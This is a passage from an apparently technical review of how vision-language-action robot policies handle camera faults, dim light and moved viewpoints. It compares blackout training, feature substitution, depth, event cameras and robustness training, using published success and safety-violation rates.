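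To find where the improvement came from, the team copied parts of a policy trained with scene blackouts into one trained without them. Copying the language model raised success under scene blackout from 22.7% to 90.0%. Copying the vision encoder and projector raised it to 38.0%, and copying the action head raised it to 26.0%. The policy therefore seems to learn to cope with a missing image mainly in the language model, which combines the two views, rather than in the vision encoder and projector, which process each image.

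The second method needs no retraining. When an image is completely black or exactly repeats the previous one, the program replaces its features with averages from normal images. It uses a separate average for each camera and each position in the image, calculated from 2,550 training images for π0.5. The averages contain no information about the current scene, but they remove the outdated information in a repeated image.

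With the scene camera frozen from the start, substituting the average raised π0.5's success from 6.0% to 68.0% and reduced object displacement by 15.3 percentage points. With the scene camera black, success also rose, from 22.7% to 64.7%, but the share of trials in which the arm displaced another object doubled, from 6.7% to 13.3%. This displacement rate is far above normal, so a return to ordinary activity can't explain it. Suh and colleagues think the policy may treat the average as a valid view and act on it, although it has no current image from that camera.

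The replacement can also lower success. When the wrist camera went black around the time of the grasp, switching the method on reduced success from 76.7% to 50.7%. GR00T also did worse with the method when the scene camera was black. An engineer who tested only a frozen scene camera would see a large improvement and miss both problems.

### Unsafe success with clean images

Robots also hit things when their cameras work perfectly. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this for 18 policies on LIBERO and nine on RoboCasa-365, a collection of simulated kitchen tasks. They left the tasks and images unchanged and checked the recorded movements afterwards. They counted a trial as unsafe if it broke any rule that applied to the task. The main rules forbid contact above 200 N, moving another object by more than 5 mm, tilting a carried object by more than 15° and any contact between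 parts of the arm itself.

Fifteen of the 18 policies succeeded in more than 90% of LIBERO trials, yet between 18% and 28% of their trials were unsafe. π0.5 succeeded in 96.6% of trials, but in 21.4% of all trials it completed the task and broke a rule on the way. In the kitchens, 38% to 56% of each policy's successes were unsafe. Unsafe contact under a camera fault is therefore only partly due to the fault, so a fair test has to compare it with the same policy's behaviour under normal images.

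The rate of unsafe trials depends heavily on the definition of unsafe. On LIBERO, an average of 22% of trials are unsafe with a force limit of 200 N, 39% with 100 N and 13% with 500 N. The limit on how far other objects may move matters just as much. On the Spatial suite with clean images, Fan and colleagues found that π0.5 moved another object by more than 5 mm in 23.5% of trials. Suh and colleagues, who set the limit at 2 cm, found displacement in 2.0%. The two teams used separately trained versions of π0.5, but the choice of limit probably explains most of the difference. *SafeStage* (2026), which checks for hazards before, during and after a task, classes about 71% of successful trials as unsafe.

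Some rules may also be impossible to satisfy. In the kitchen task of moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful attempt by every policy broke at least one rule. Fan and colleagues treat this as a sign that the task or the rule may need changing.

Simulated forces are also uncertain. Fan and colleagues warn that the physics engine smooths out brief impacts and that the size of its forces is partly an artefact. On LIBERO, the typical breach of the force limit lasted a single control step, or 0.05 seconds. Counting only breaches of at least two steps removed 64% of the force violations, but 10% to 22% of trials by the 15 most successful policies were still unsafe. The sustained-force measure in the camera-fault experiment is less affected by such spikes because it requires five steps in a row.

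A small pilot with an SO-101 arm adds a little evidence from hardware. Fan and colleagues judged videos of the trials and classed four of the 26 successful ones as unsafe.

Better training can reduce the baseline rate of unsafe trials. Fan and colleagues collected 607 pairs of successful trials. Both trials in a pair began from the same state, but only one was safe, and they trained π0.5 to prefer the safe one. On the Spatial suite, the share of safe trials rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs, and success fell slightly.

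### Risk that rises before success collapses

A rule with a single limit can't distinguish a hand that passes 1 mm outside a danger zone from one that stays well clear of it. Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-VLA*, also measure near misses. They added hazards such as hot pans, fragile objects and table edges to 66 scenarios in RoboTwin, a robot simulator. Each kind of hazard $k$ has a safety margin $q_{k,t}$ at time $t$, such as the distance from the hand to a hot pan minus the smallest permitted distance. A negative margin is a violation, and a margin between zero and a buffer $\epsilon_k$ is a warning. The cost for each step and the cumulative cost over the trial are

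$$c_{k,t} = g_k\big(\max(0,\ \epsilon_k - q_{k,t})\big), \qquad C = \sum_k w_k \sum_t c_{k,t}$$

where $g_k$ increases as the hand goes deeper into the buffer and $w_k$ is the weight of each kind of hazard.

Suppose the smallest permitted distance is 5 cm, the buffer is 4 cm, the weight is 1 and $g_k$ leaves its input unchanged. A hand 7 cm from the pan has a margin of 2 cm, which is 2 cm short of the buffer, so it adds a cost of 2 at every step. If it stays there for 50 steps, the total cost reaches 100 without a violation.

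Every trial also falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it succeeded and whether it broke a hard limit. The table shows the percentage of trials in each group, and the last column shows the average cost after the benchmark's normalization.

| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 42 | 6 | 37 | 15 | 0.18 |
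| RDT | 30 | 10 | 34 | 26 | 0.29 |
| Diffusion Policy | 24 | 10 | 34 | 32 | 0.34 |
| ACT | 20 | 12 | 31 | 37 | 0.39 |

The weaker policies were not more cautious. ACT's failures were unsafe 54% of the time, compared with 29% for OpenVLA-OFT. *SafeManip* (2026) reports a similar pattern in two other sets of tasks. In situations where a safety rule could apply, robots were about 1.7 to 7 times as likely to break it in failed trials as in successful ones. Because this rate is per situation, the length of failed trials does not fully explain why they are more dangerous.

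Lyu and colleagues then degraded the images for five policies in ten of the scenarios. They changed the light, then the appearance of the scene, then the viewpoint or visibility, and finally added an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to mislead the network. Each level kept the changes from the one before. Cost rose earlier and more sharply than when they changed the instructions, and it began rising before the rate of safe success collapsed. A robot with a slightly degraded view may therefore still complete many tasks while passing closer to hot or fragile things. Because the changes accumulate, the experiment can't show how much each one contributes. The highest level also includes a deliberate attack rather than an ordinary fault.

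The cost also depends on the buffers and weights the designers chose. Fan and colleagues list the benchmark's thresholds as unspecified in its public description, so other teams can't easily check how much the results depend on them. The comparison between policies is more reliable than the absolute cost because all the policies faced the same rules.

Degraded images don't always lead to more collisions. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained π0.5 on collision-free demonstrations, drawn from a collection of 19,664, with varied textures, lighting and camera positions. Any safety violation during testing ended the trial as a failure. On tasks with obstacles on the table, the robot collided in 2.7% of trials with normal images, 3.3% with image noise and 4.7% with a changed viewpoint. Success stayed between 58% and 61%. With ten trials per task and three random seeds, these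 differences in collision rate amount to a few trials. Moving the objects raised the rate more, to 6.3%.

This suggests that varied training can keep a policy from hitting things when the image changes moderately. But the policy still failed the task without a collision in about 39% of normal trials. In the failures that Cui and colleagues examined, the arm often hesitated, swung back and forth until time ran out, or picked up the wrong object. The experiment did not include black or frozen images.

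Other policies were less stable. In *MANIGUARD* (2026), safe success fell when the observations changed, and the most harmful change differed between policies. For a fine-tuned π0.5, safe success fell most when the surroundings or the target changed.

### What injury records cover

None of these experiments measured injuries to people. Records from workplaces do, but they mostly concern conventional industrial robots, which usually repeat programmed movements.

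*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 robot accidents in severe-injury reports to the US workplace safety regulator from 2015 to 2022. Fifty-four of the accidents involved stationary robots and caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The reports show how badly a robot can hurt someone, but they exclude minor injuries by design.

Insurance claims include minor injuries. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims, of which 85% involved only medical care or at most seven days off work. The number of claims fell by 51% over the period. More than half came from contact with objects or equipment, but about a fifth came from overexertion, such as lifting robot parts, rather than from a robot moving wrongly. Each claim describes the incident in one to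 three sentences, which is usually too little to tell whether a bad camera image contributed.

Suh and colleagues also say at the start of their paper that unexpected activation accounts for more than 60% of human–robot accidents. That figure comes from *Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* (2025), an analysis of 303 accident reports. It doesn't cover sensor and signal communication errors, which the analysis puts in a separate category and which are closer to what happens when a camera freezes. Those errors became more frequent in the later reports.

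All these figures are counts of accidents and don't include the hours people spent near robots, so we can't calculate a risk per hour of work from them. The US severe-injury reports and the Ohio claims also end in 2022 or earlier, before VLA policies came into wider use, so they can't show how often a VLA policy with a faulty camera would injure someone.

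## Wrist cameras, several views, depth and event sensors

A robot with a single camera has no other view of the scene when that camera's image degrades. Engineers can add a second camera, a depth sensor or an event camera, and the arm's joint readings can make up for some of the lost information. An extra sensor helps only if it supplies the missing information and the policy has learned to use it.

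### With and without a wrist camera

Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT that uses only the scene camera and compared it with the standard version, which also uses a wrist camera. The table gives success rates in percent from their first study.

| Condition | Both cameras | Scene camera only | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 97.1 | 95.3 | +1.8 |
| Scene camera moved | 59.7 | 16.8 | +42.9 |
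| Image noise | 76.7 | 51.4 | +25.3 |
| New light | 85.8 | 68.2 | +17.6 |
| Reworded instruction | 81.5 | 73.2 | +8.3 |
| New object layout | 77.1 | 72.3 | +4.8 |
| New background | 92.4 | 92.5 | −0.1 |
| New arm start pose | 37.2 | 43.7 | −6.5 |

The wrist camera adds 43 points when the scene camera moves, but seems to add almost nothing on the standard tasks. The policy did slightly worse with the wrist camera when the arm started in a new pose, possibly because the camera moves with the hand, so a new start pose changes its view from the first image. The versions with and without the wrist camera came from separate training runs, so the smaller differences may have nothing to do with the camera.

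Fei and colleagues conclude that the wrist camera explains much of the robustness to new lighting, because lighting mainly changes the scene view. Their test with a black scene image shows that the wrist view is often enough to finish a task, but it doesn't show that new lighting changes the wrist image less than the scene image, since the same lamp lights both views.

### One camera can't replace the other

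Suh and colleagues tested which parts of each view matter by hiding the robot or the objects from one camera. They stopped rendering those parts for that camera only, so the other camera still showed everything and the arm could still touch and lift the invisible objects. The table gives success rates in percent on LIBERO-Spatial, with 150 trials per cell. Each pair compares policies trained with and without proprioception.

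| Hidden from one camera | π0.5, with / without | GR00T, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| Scene view: arm links | 93.3 / 90.7 | 96.7 / 88.7 |
| Scene view: arm links and palm of the gripper | 63.3 / 18.7 | 74.0 / 44.0 |
| Scene view: whole robot | 50.7 / 13.3 | 46.7 / 23.3 |
| Scene view: objects | 42.0 / 36.0 | 82.7 / 57.3 |
| Wrist view: fingers | 59.3 / 25.3 | 88.0 / 12.7 |
| Wrist view: whole robot | 49.3 / 6.7 | 73.3 / 4.7 |
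| Wrist view: objects | 2.7 / 2.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

All four policies succeeded in at least 93% of trials when nothing was hidden. Hiding the objects from the wrist camera cut success rates to between 0% and 2.7%, although the scene camera still showed every object. Joint readings made no difference to success in that case but reduced unintended contact, from 12.6% to 9.5% of time steps for π0.5.

A wrist image that shows the scene without its objects may do more harm than a completely black one. On the same suite, π0.5 with proprioception succeeded in 2.7% of trials when the objects were missing from the wrist image and in 21.3% when the image was black. Without the objects, the image falsely shows an empty table, and the policy may act on it.

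Suh and colleagues also gave the models conflicting camera images, in which the target object had moved 3 cm in one view but not the other. They compared the resulting change in the predicted movement with the change when both views showed the new position. When π0.5's hand was within 6 cm of the target, moving the object in the wrist view alone typically produced 87% of the full adjustment, while moving it in the scene view alone produced 3%. At distances of 24 to 40 cm, the figures were 61% for the wrist view and 38% for the scene view. GR00T relied mainly on the wrist view even at that distance (89% against 9%).

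Close to an object, these policies follow the wrist camera almost completely rather than checking it against the scene camera, so an accurate scene image does little to offset a wrong wrist image. The team measured predicted movements without carrying them out, so the percentages don't translate directly into success rates.

### What joint readings add

Proprioception makes little difference when both cameras work, but it matters more when one goes black. Across three LIBERO suites, Suh and colleagues' π0.5 succeeded in 93.1% of normal trials with proprioception and 94.4% without. The table shows percentages of LIBERO-Spatial trials with a black wrist image.

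| Measure | Start of the blackout | π0.5, with / without | GR00T, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Start of trial | 21.3 / 0.0 | 8.0 / 0.0 |
| Excess joint speed | Start of trial | 0.0 / 21.3 | 3.3 / 18.0 |
| Success | After gripper closes | 77.3 / 20.0 | 58.0 / 20.0 |
| Dropped object | After gripper closes | 4.0 / 28.7 | 6.7 / 42.7 |

The joint readings include the position of the gripper's fingers. Without them or a wrist view, the policy has only the scene image to show whether the gripper is open or closed, which may be why it drops objects so often. GR00T also came close to a joint limit in 75.3% of trials without proprioception and 20.7% with it.

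π0.5 almost never succeeded when the wrist image was frozen from the start of the trial, whether or not it had joint readings. The version with joint readings also touched other things more often (19.5% of time steps, against 12.6% without them). Accurate joint readings evidently don't stop a policy from relying on an outdated image.

The trials on a real WidowX arm gave a similar result. With a faulty scene camera, π0.5 succeeded in 14 of 20 trials with proprioception (joint readings) and in none without it. When the wrist camera's image was black, both versions failed every trial, but the version without proprioception typically came within 0.4° of a joint limit, compared with 9.6° for the version with it. Each version came from a single training run, so some of these differences could be due to chance in training.

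Forcing a trained policy to attend more to its joint readings doesn't compensate for losing the scene camera. Suh and colleagues increased the weight of the joint-reading tokens in π0.5's attention layers while that camera was black. Success fell from 24.7% to 14.7% when they multiplied the weight by 2.7, and to zero when they multiplied it by 55.

Proprioception can also become a shortcut that policies depend on but could largely do without. Tu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ViewPACT*, found that hiding the joint readings from several policies trained on LIBERO sharply reduced success, but that retraining the policies on images alone recovered much of the loss. The ViewPACT policy receives only colour images when it runs. During training it also estimates where the hand and the relevant objects are relative to the camera. With unfamiliar scene-camera positions, this raised its average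 success in simulation from 37.4% to 78.4%. On four real tasks it averaged 68.1%, compared with 3.1% for ordinary behaviour cloning from a fixed view and 30.6% for the best alternative tested.

These results are consistent with the blackout tests, because joint readings can hinder visual learning when the cameras work and still prevent drops and extreme joint movements when a camera fails.

### How depth becomes a point cloud

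A depth camera records how far away the surface at each pixel is. If pixel $(u, v)$ has depth $Z$, its position in the robot's coordinates is

$$X_{\text{robot}} = R\,\big(Z\,K^{-1}\,(u, v, 1)^\top\big) + t$$

where $K$ describes the lens, and $R$ and $t$ give the camera's orientation and position relative to the robot's base. With a focal length of 270 pixels, for example, a point 100 pixels to the right of the image centre and 80 cm away lies 30 cm to the right of the camera's central line. Repeating this for every pixel produces a point cloud, a list of 3D positions on the visible surfaces.

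Once the points share the robot's coordinates, software can merge point clouds from several cameras. *Learning to See and Act* (2025) merges clouds from four cameras, including one on the wrist, and discards everything outside the workspace. A raw cloud usually needs further cleaning before a policy can use it. *ManiVID-3D* (2025) crops the cloud, removes large flat surfaces such as the table, deletes isolated points that are probably measurement errors and rescales the rest. It then thins the cloud with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the point farthest from those already chosen, so the remaining points still cover the whole shape.

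A point cloud without colour should not change when someone paints the wall or dims the lamp, because it contains only positions. It should also stay the same when the camera moves. The pixel and depth values change, but new values of $R$ and $t$ put each point back in the same place, provided someone measures the camera's new position and orientation. If the camera turns by 1° and the software keeps the old calibration, every point 1 m away shifts by about 17 mm. In a merged cloud, that camera's points then no longer line up with the others, and a cup can appear to have two edges.

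Even with perfect calibration, a camera captures only the side of an object that faces it, so a point cloud from a new position has different gaps. *Beyond Viewpoint Generalization* (2026) tested the effect on 3D Diffusion Policy (DP3), a widely used policy that takes point clouds instead of images. Training DP3 on clouds from additional nearby viewpoints raised its success even when the test used only the original viewpoint, so a 3D policy trained from one camera can miss useful geometry.

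Depth measurements can also fail. Many depth sensors compare two images or measure infrared light that they project onto the scene. Glass lets much of this light through and polished metal reflects it elsewhere, so the depth data can have holes or misplaced points. *EquiForm* (2026) states that policies trained on nearly perfect point clouds often perform much worse on sparse or noisy ones.

*StereoPolicy* (2026) found that policies using point clouds performed poorly on real robots because noisy depth removed or distorted the parts of the scene that mattered. These policies also depended heavily on careful cleaning of the data. A policy given both images from a stereo camera, with no depth calculation, did better than policies given one colour image, colour plus depth, or a point cloud. The paper qualifies this result for transparent objects. Giving a VLA policy the stereo pair also helped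 it with precise actions on a mobile robot, such as pressing a button or putting the gripper through a radio's handle.

### Point clouds in dim light

The best-controlled lighting comparison of DP3 with image policies is in *Color Equivariant Representations Enable Illumination Robust Diffusion Policies*, by Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026). They trained each policy on 40 demonstrations per task, all recorded in normal light, and ran it on a real Franka arm. They then replaced the ceiling lights with dimmer studio lights from the side, which reduced average image brightness by 27% on the scene camera and 35% on the wrist camera.

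One task was to pick up and place a piece of fruit, which the robot could do by shape alone. Putting the red beanbag in a tray and wiping a red mark off a whiteboard also required colour. The table shows the number of successes in normal light and then in reduced light, out of ten trials per task in each condition.

| Policy | Input | Fruit task (of 10) | Two colour tasks (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
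| Diffusion Policy | Colour images | 9 → 2 | 17 → 5 |
| DP3 | Point cloud | 10 → 9 | 6 → 7 |
| DP3-RGB | Point cloud with colour | 9 → 6 | 18 → 7 |
| CARROT | Colour images, special encoder | 9 → 7 | 17 → 15 |

Changes in lighting hardly affected plain DP3, but it did poorly on the colour tasks even in normal light, because a red mark on a whiteboard has no shape that a depth camera can detect. Adding colour to the points let the policy solve those tasks in normal light but also made it sensitive to lighting.

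CARROT, Yang and colleagues' own policy, did best overall in reduced light without depth input. Its encoder makes eight copies of each image with the brightness shifted by different amounts, processes them with the same filters and keeps the strongest response at each place. A uniform change in brightness then mostly changes which copy gives the strongest response, while the response stays about the same. The mathematical guarantee covers only uniform shifts that don't clip any pixels, so it doesn't cover the result under a side lamp. The design doesn't address changes in the colour of the light.

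Each cell for the fruit task covers only ten trials, but Diffusion Policy's total fall from 26 to 7 successes out of 30 is far too large to be chance. None of these policies is a VLA model. Training on web images may already give a VLA policy some of the tolerance that a small policy gets from a point cloud or a special encoder.

### Point clouds and moved cameras

Nakura, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies*, compared 3D and image policies when the cameras moved. A simulated arm had to open a cabinet by a small knob, using two cameras behind its shoulders and one on its wrist. The shoulder cameras either stayed fixed or took random positions in every demonstration and test. Policies were scored on how far they opened the door as a percentage of the expert's result, averaged over three training runs with 100 test cases.

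| Policy | Fixed cameras | Random cameras | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 56.1 | 33.2 | 59% |
| ACT | 58.9 | 39.2 | 67% |
| DP3 | 50.9 | 43.9 | 86% |
| VGP, with positions in the image | 59.1 | 39.5 | 67% |
| VGP, with positions in 3D | 69.1 | 64.4 | 93% |

As expected, DP3 tolerated random cameras better than Diffusion Policy and ACT, though the simulator also gave it the exact outline of the cabinet. But it scored lowest with fixed cameras, and VGP, the team's own policy, did much better in both conditions. Nakura and colleagues note that 3D encoders lack the large-scale pretraining available for image encoders, and that thinning the point cloud loses fine detail.

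VGP keeps the colour images and a pretrained image encoder, and uses depth only to work out where each image patch lies relative to the robot. It then builds these positions into the attention mechanism, which compares a query vector $q$ from one place with a key vector $k$ from another. The network rotates each vector by angles proportional to its 3D position $p$. Writing $\mathcal{R}$ for this rotation, the comparison becomes

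$$\langle \mathcal{R}(p_i)\,q,\ \mathcal{R}(p_j)\,k\rangle = q^\top \mathcal{R}(p_j - p_i)\,k$$

The policy uses only the difference between positions, $p_j - p_i$. If the knob is 10 cm in front of the gripper, that offset is the same wherever the camera is. Ordinary image policies instead encode the patch's row and column, which change whenever the camera moves.

Diffusion Policy compresses each image into a short summary before it predicts a movement. When Nakura and colleagues compressed VGP's features into one summary by max pooling, its score fell from 69.1 to 60.0 with fixed cameras and from 64.4 to 35.1 with random ones. Letting the encoder compare the camera views with one another helped far less than shared coordinates and detailed features did. Across three tasks with random cameras, the average score was 63.5 with this comparison and 61.5 without it.

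The study also weakens the case for telling a policy where its camera is. Jiang and colleagues found that per-pixel camera coordinates helped several policies, but in this setup policies given those coordinates scored 39.5 on the cabinet, the same as with ordinary image positions. Policies given images redrawn from standard viewpoints, a form of view correction, scored 52.8. The policies in this study also received proprioception, which Jiang and colleagues left out, and this may explain part of the disagreement.

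When the camera angle was outside the training range, VGP's score fell to 51.4, still better than the 45.6 for redrawn images. VGP tolerated the calibration error that the team expects on a real robot, about 1 cm and 1°, but got worse as noise in the depth images increased. It had trained without either kind of error in this test.

### How an event camera works

Depth adds geometry, but it can't restore the texture and colour that disappear in the dark. An event camera is a different answer to low light and motion blur. Each of its pixels works independently and sends a signal, called an event, when the brightness $I$ it receives has changed by a set proportion since its last event:

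$$\left|\ln I(t) - \ln I(t_{\text{last}})\right| \ge C$$

With $C = 0.2$, a rise in brightness of about 22% triggers an event. Because the rule depends on the ratio of new to old brightness, the edge of a moving cup can trigger events in a dim room much as it does in a bright one. Each event consists of the pixel's position, the time to within microseconds, and whether the brightness rose or fell. The sensor has no exposure time during which a moving edge could smear.

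In steady light, a motionless event camera facing a still scene produces almost nothing except noise. Zhai therefore mounted the E-VLA camera on the robot's wrist, where the arm's movement generates events. The camera, a DAVIS346, also takes ordinary colour images through the same lens, so the events line up with the image pixels.

E-VLA adds events to SmolVLA in two ways. The simpler one overlays recent events on the colour image before it reaches the encoder, which requires no new parameters. The other uses an adapter, a small network that processes the events separately and merges the result into the image encoder at four depths. The adapter adds 13 million parameters, less than 3% of the model.

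The system also needs a rule for how many events to collect for each image. A fixed time window works badly because a fast-moving arm fills it with events and a slow one leaves it nearly empty. Using the latest 2,000 events worked best, with an average score of 94.2% across light levels, compared with 82.5% for the best fixed window, 20 milliseconds.

### E-VLA in dim light and under blur

Zhai trained the policies on 724 demonstrations recorded at 40 to 200 lux and tested them on an SO100 arm. The table shows percentage scores for picking up an object and placing it in a cup, with ten object positions per light level. A trial earned partial credit if the robot only picked up the object, so the scores are not strict success rates.

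| Input | 75 lux | 40 lux | 35 lux | 30 lux | 25 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour image only | 100 | 80 | 70 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Events painted on the image | 100 | 100 | 85 | 75 | 65 | 60 |
| Event adapter | 100 | 100 | 95 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The adapter performed better in light dimmer than it had been trained on. When Zhai trained only on demonstrations at 200 lux and tested at 20 lux, the adapter scored 45%, painted events 10% and the image-only policy zero.

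But this comparison exaggerates the advantage over an ordinary robot camera. The colour images had a fixed exposure of 10 milliseconds and a fixed low gain, and looked rather dark even at 200 lux. Cowling's policies, whose cameras adjusted their exposure automatically, showed no clear loss at 45 lux. Zhai's blur test also suggests that longer exposure can help. With 100-millisecond exposures, the image-only policy still scored 100% on the same task. At 300 milliseconds it scored 40%, compared with 90% for painted events and 85% for the adapter. At one second, the image-only policy scored 0%, painted events 20% and the adapter 25%. Because the frame rate limits exposure time, the longest exposures in this test are well outside normal use.

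Events lack some of the information in a colour image. In a task that required sorting objects by colour, E-VLA grasped them reliably in the dark but often put them in the wrong cup. An object held still in the gripper produces few events, and those events carry little information about its colour. When the robot had to stack one cube on another, the cube in the gripper blocked the wrist camera's view, and the event sensor shared that blocked view. At light levels below those in the table, performance held up until about 2 lux, where sensor noise began to obscure the real events.

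### Event-VLA on a Franka arm

*Event-VLA* uses a larger model and adds the events at a later stage. It turns the last 40 milliseconds of events into an image with three channels: very recent changes, changes that stand out from their surroundings, and all changes over the window. Features from this image bypass the language model and join its output just before the policy predicts the action, and a learned gate controls how much they contribute. The design is meant to protect what the model learned from ordinary images. With events switched off, the policy still averaged 96.2% on standard LIBERO, compared with 96.5% when they were on.

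Late merging is also fast. In simulation with severely darkened images, the policy succeeded in 95.6% of trials and took 2 milliseconds more per prediction than a version without events. Processing the events together with the images and words gave nearly the same success rate, 95.1%, but took 63 milliseconds more.

On a real Franka arm, the policy learned four tasks from 80 demonstrations. Each cell in the table gives the success rate in percent over 40 trials, ten per task.

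| Policy | Normal light | Low light | Near-dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 75.0 | 55.0 | 15.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 70.0 | 57.5 | 12.5 |
| Event-VLA | 72.5 | 70.0 | 52.5 |

In near-darkness, Event-VLA succeeded in 21 of 40 trials and π0 in 6. With samples this small, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 18 to 57 percentage points, but it is clearly real. In low light, Event-VLA had 6 more successes than π0, a difference that could be due to chance.

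Besides the robot's wrist and scene cameras, Event-VLA had a DAVIS event camera, which π0 and OpenVLA-OFT could not use. The extra viewpoint might explain some of the gain, but probably not most, since Event-VLA had no advantage in normal light.

The simulated result looks too optimistic as a guide to real darkness. Severe simulated darkness barely affected the policy, but near-darkness lowered its performance on the real arm by 20 points. Software generated the simulated events, and the paper acknowledges that they may not reproduce a real sensor's noise, timing and calibration errors. An event camera also adds hardware that can fail and that engineers have to mount, calibrate and synchronise with the other cameras.

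## Training policies to withstand degraded images

Engineers can retrain a policy on altered images, each paired with the correct movement, so that it stops depending on the details that the alterations change. This adds no hardware to the robot and usually no computing time when the policy runs. However, engineers have to guess which alterations the robot will meet, and training on one kind of degraded image may not help with another.

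### Five routes and their assumptions

| Route | What the policy trains on | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation of simulated scenes (domain randomisation) | Simulated runs with random lights, textures and camera positions | Real conditions fall within the simulated range |
| Image augmentation | Recorded images with added noise, blur, colour changes or shifts, paired with the original movements | The original movement is still right, and the image still shows enough to find it |
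| Demonstrations under changed conditions | New recordings in dim light, from a new viewpoint and so on | Someone knows the conditions in advance and has time to record them |
| Consistency penalty | Clean and altered images of the same moment | The alteration affects only the picture, not the task |
| Broad pretraining | Large collections of web and robot data | The data include similar conditions, and later fine-tuning doesn't erase what the policy learned from them |

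Relit demonstrations and redrawn viewpoints are elaborate forms of augmentation. A consistency penalty works differently, because it compares two predictions by the same policy:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}(o) + \lambda\, D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o),\ \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid \omega(o))\big)$$

Here $\omega$ alters the observation $o$, and $D$ measures how much the predicted movement changes as a result. The second term needs no recorded movement, so it could also be computed on images without demonstrations. But if the prediction from the clean image is wrong, the penalty trains the policy to repeat the mistake on the altered one.

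Augmentation and consistency penalties can both backfire when the alteration hides the object. If a black square covers the cup in every view, the policy can reproduce the demonstrated movement only by going where the cup usually stood, so training reinforces the shortcut that makes policies fragile. If a second camera still has a clear view, the same training can teach the policy to use that view, as blackout training did.

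### RobustVLA's worst-case training

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, tested policies under 17 perturbations, of which five affect the robot's actions, six its camera images, three its surroundings and three the instruction. The machine-learning conference ICLR published the work in 2026 as *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model Against Multi-Modal Perturbations*.

Their method adds two terms to π0's ordinary flow-matching loss. Let $A$ be the demonstrated movement, $\epsilon$ the random numbers the head starts from, $A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\epsilon$ the partly formed movement and $u = A - \epsilon$ the correct direction of change. The three terms are

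$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_\theta(A^\tau, o) - u\rVert^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}} = \max_{\eta}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_\theta(A^\tau, \omega(o)+\eta) - u\rVert^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} = \max_{\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_\theta(A^\tau+\tau\Delta,\ o) - (u+\Delta)\rVert^2$$

and training minimises their sum. The input term replaces the observation with an altered version $\omega(o)$ and adds image noise $\eta$ of up to 8 brightness steps out of 255. A short search chooses the noise that raises the loss most. Guo and colleagues describe this as enforcing consistent actions, but the formula compares the prediction with the demonstrated movement, not with the policy's own prediction from the clean image. It is therefore closer to worst-case augmentation than to the consistency penalty above.

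The output term adds an error $\Delta$ to the demonstrated movement, chosen to be as harmful as possible within a limit of 1.5% of an action's full range. The network learns to fit both the exact movement and slightly wrong ones, which should keep it from depending on a single precise path.

With many possible alterations, the program also has to choose which one to practise at each training step $n$. It picks the alteration with the highest value of

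$$r_n(\omega) + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n_\omega}}$$

where $r_n(\omega)$ is how much the alteration has been raising the loss and $n_\omega$ is how often the program has already used it. The first part favours harmful alterations, and the second makes sure that rarely used ones get another try.

The table gives LIBERO success rates in percent. The "random alterations" policy is π0 trained on randomly chosen input perturbations, a simple form of domain randomisation. The "output term only" policy never trained on altered images.

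| Condition | π0 | Random alterations | Output term only | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 96.0 | 94.8 | 96.0 | 95.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 51.4 | 64.1 | 55.7 | 93.8 |
| 10% of pixels black or white | 20.8 | 54.5 | 40.8 | 93.8 |
| Blur | 93.7 | 88.7 | 94.1 | 95.5 |
| Colour changes | 61.7 | 54.0 | 53.9 | 69.5 |
| Image rotated by up to 20° | 73.3 | 85.9 | 64.1 | 94.4 |
| Image shifted by up to 15% | 74.6 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 92.7 |
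| New lighting | 94.3 | 89.0 | 94.6 | 95.6 |
| Average of all 17 perturbations | 62.6 | 61.8 | 64.8 | 76.6 |

The paper's headline gains of 12.6 points on π0 and 10.4 on OpenVLA are measured against BYOVLA, a competing method that edits distracting regions out of the image while the robot runs. The gains over the unmodified policies are 14.0 points on π0 and 13.2 on OpenVLA.

Most of the improvement on images comes from the input term. Across the six image faults, π0 averages 62.6%, while a version with only the input term averages 87.0% and the full method averages 90.0%. Choosing alterations by how much harm they do also helps, as the score is 75.6% when both terms are kept but alterations are chosen at random. Training on plain random alterations did poorly overall, and Guo and colleagues suspect that the policy overfitted to a few easy ones. That result applies to one recipe, and retraining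 on many random camera positions worked well in other experiments.

The blur in this test was mild, and unmodified π0 succeeded 93.7% of the time, so the result is weak evidence about the heavy blur that makes most policies fail. On OpenVLA, success rose most with noise (from 0.8% to 60.9%) and blur (from 59.3% to 80.9%). It rose by only about four percentage points with rotated or shifted images.

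Guo and colleagues then trained policies for a real Fairino FR5 arm on 25 demonstrations for each of four tasks. Every policy succeeded in all trials without perturbations. They also ran trials with four groups of perturbations, which included a neon lamp, extra objects, digital image faults, disturbed motors and misheard speech, with ten trials per task in each group. Across all four groups, RobustVLA's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than π0's. This figure includes the motor and speech perturbations, so it doesn't measure visual robustness alone.

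Adding ordinary demonstrations also helped, but not as much. On one task, π0's success rate under perturbation rose from 37.5% with 25 demonstrations to 60.0% with 50 and 65.0% with 100. RobustVLA reached 92.5% with 25 demonstrations and 95.0% with 100.

### STRONG-VLA's two stages

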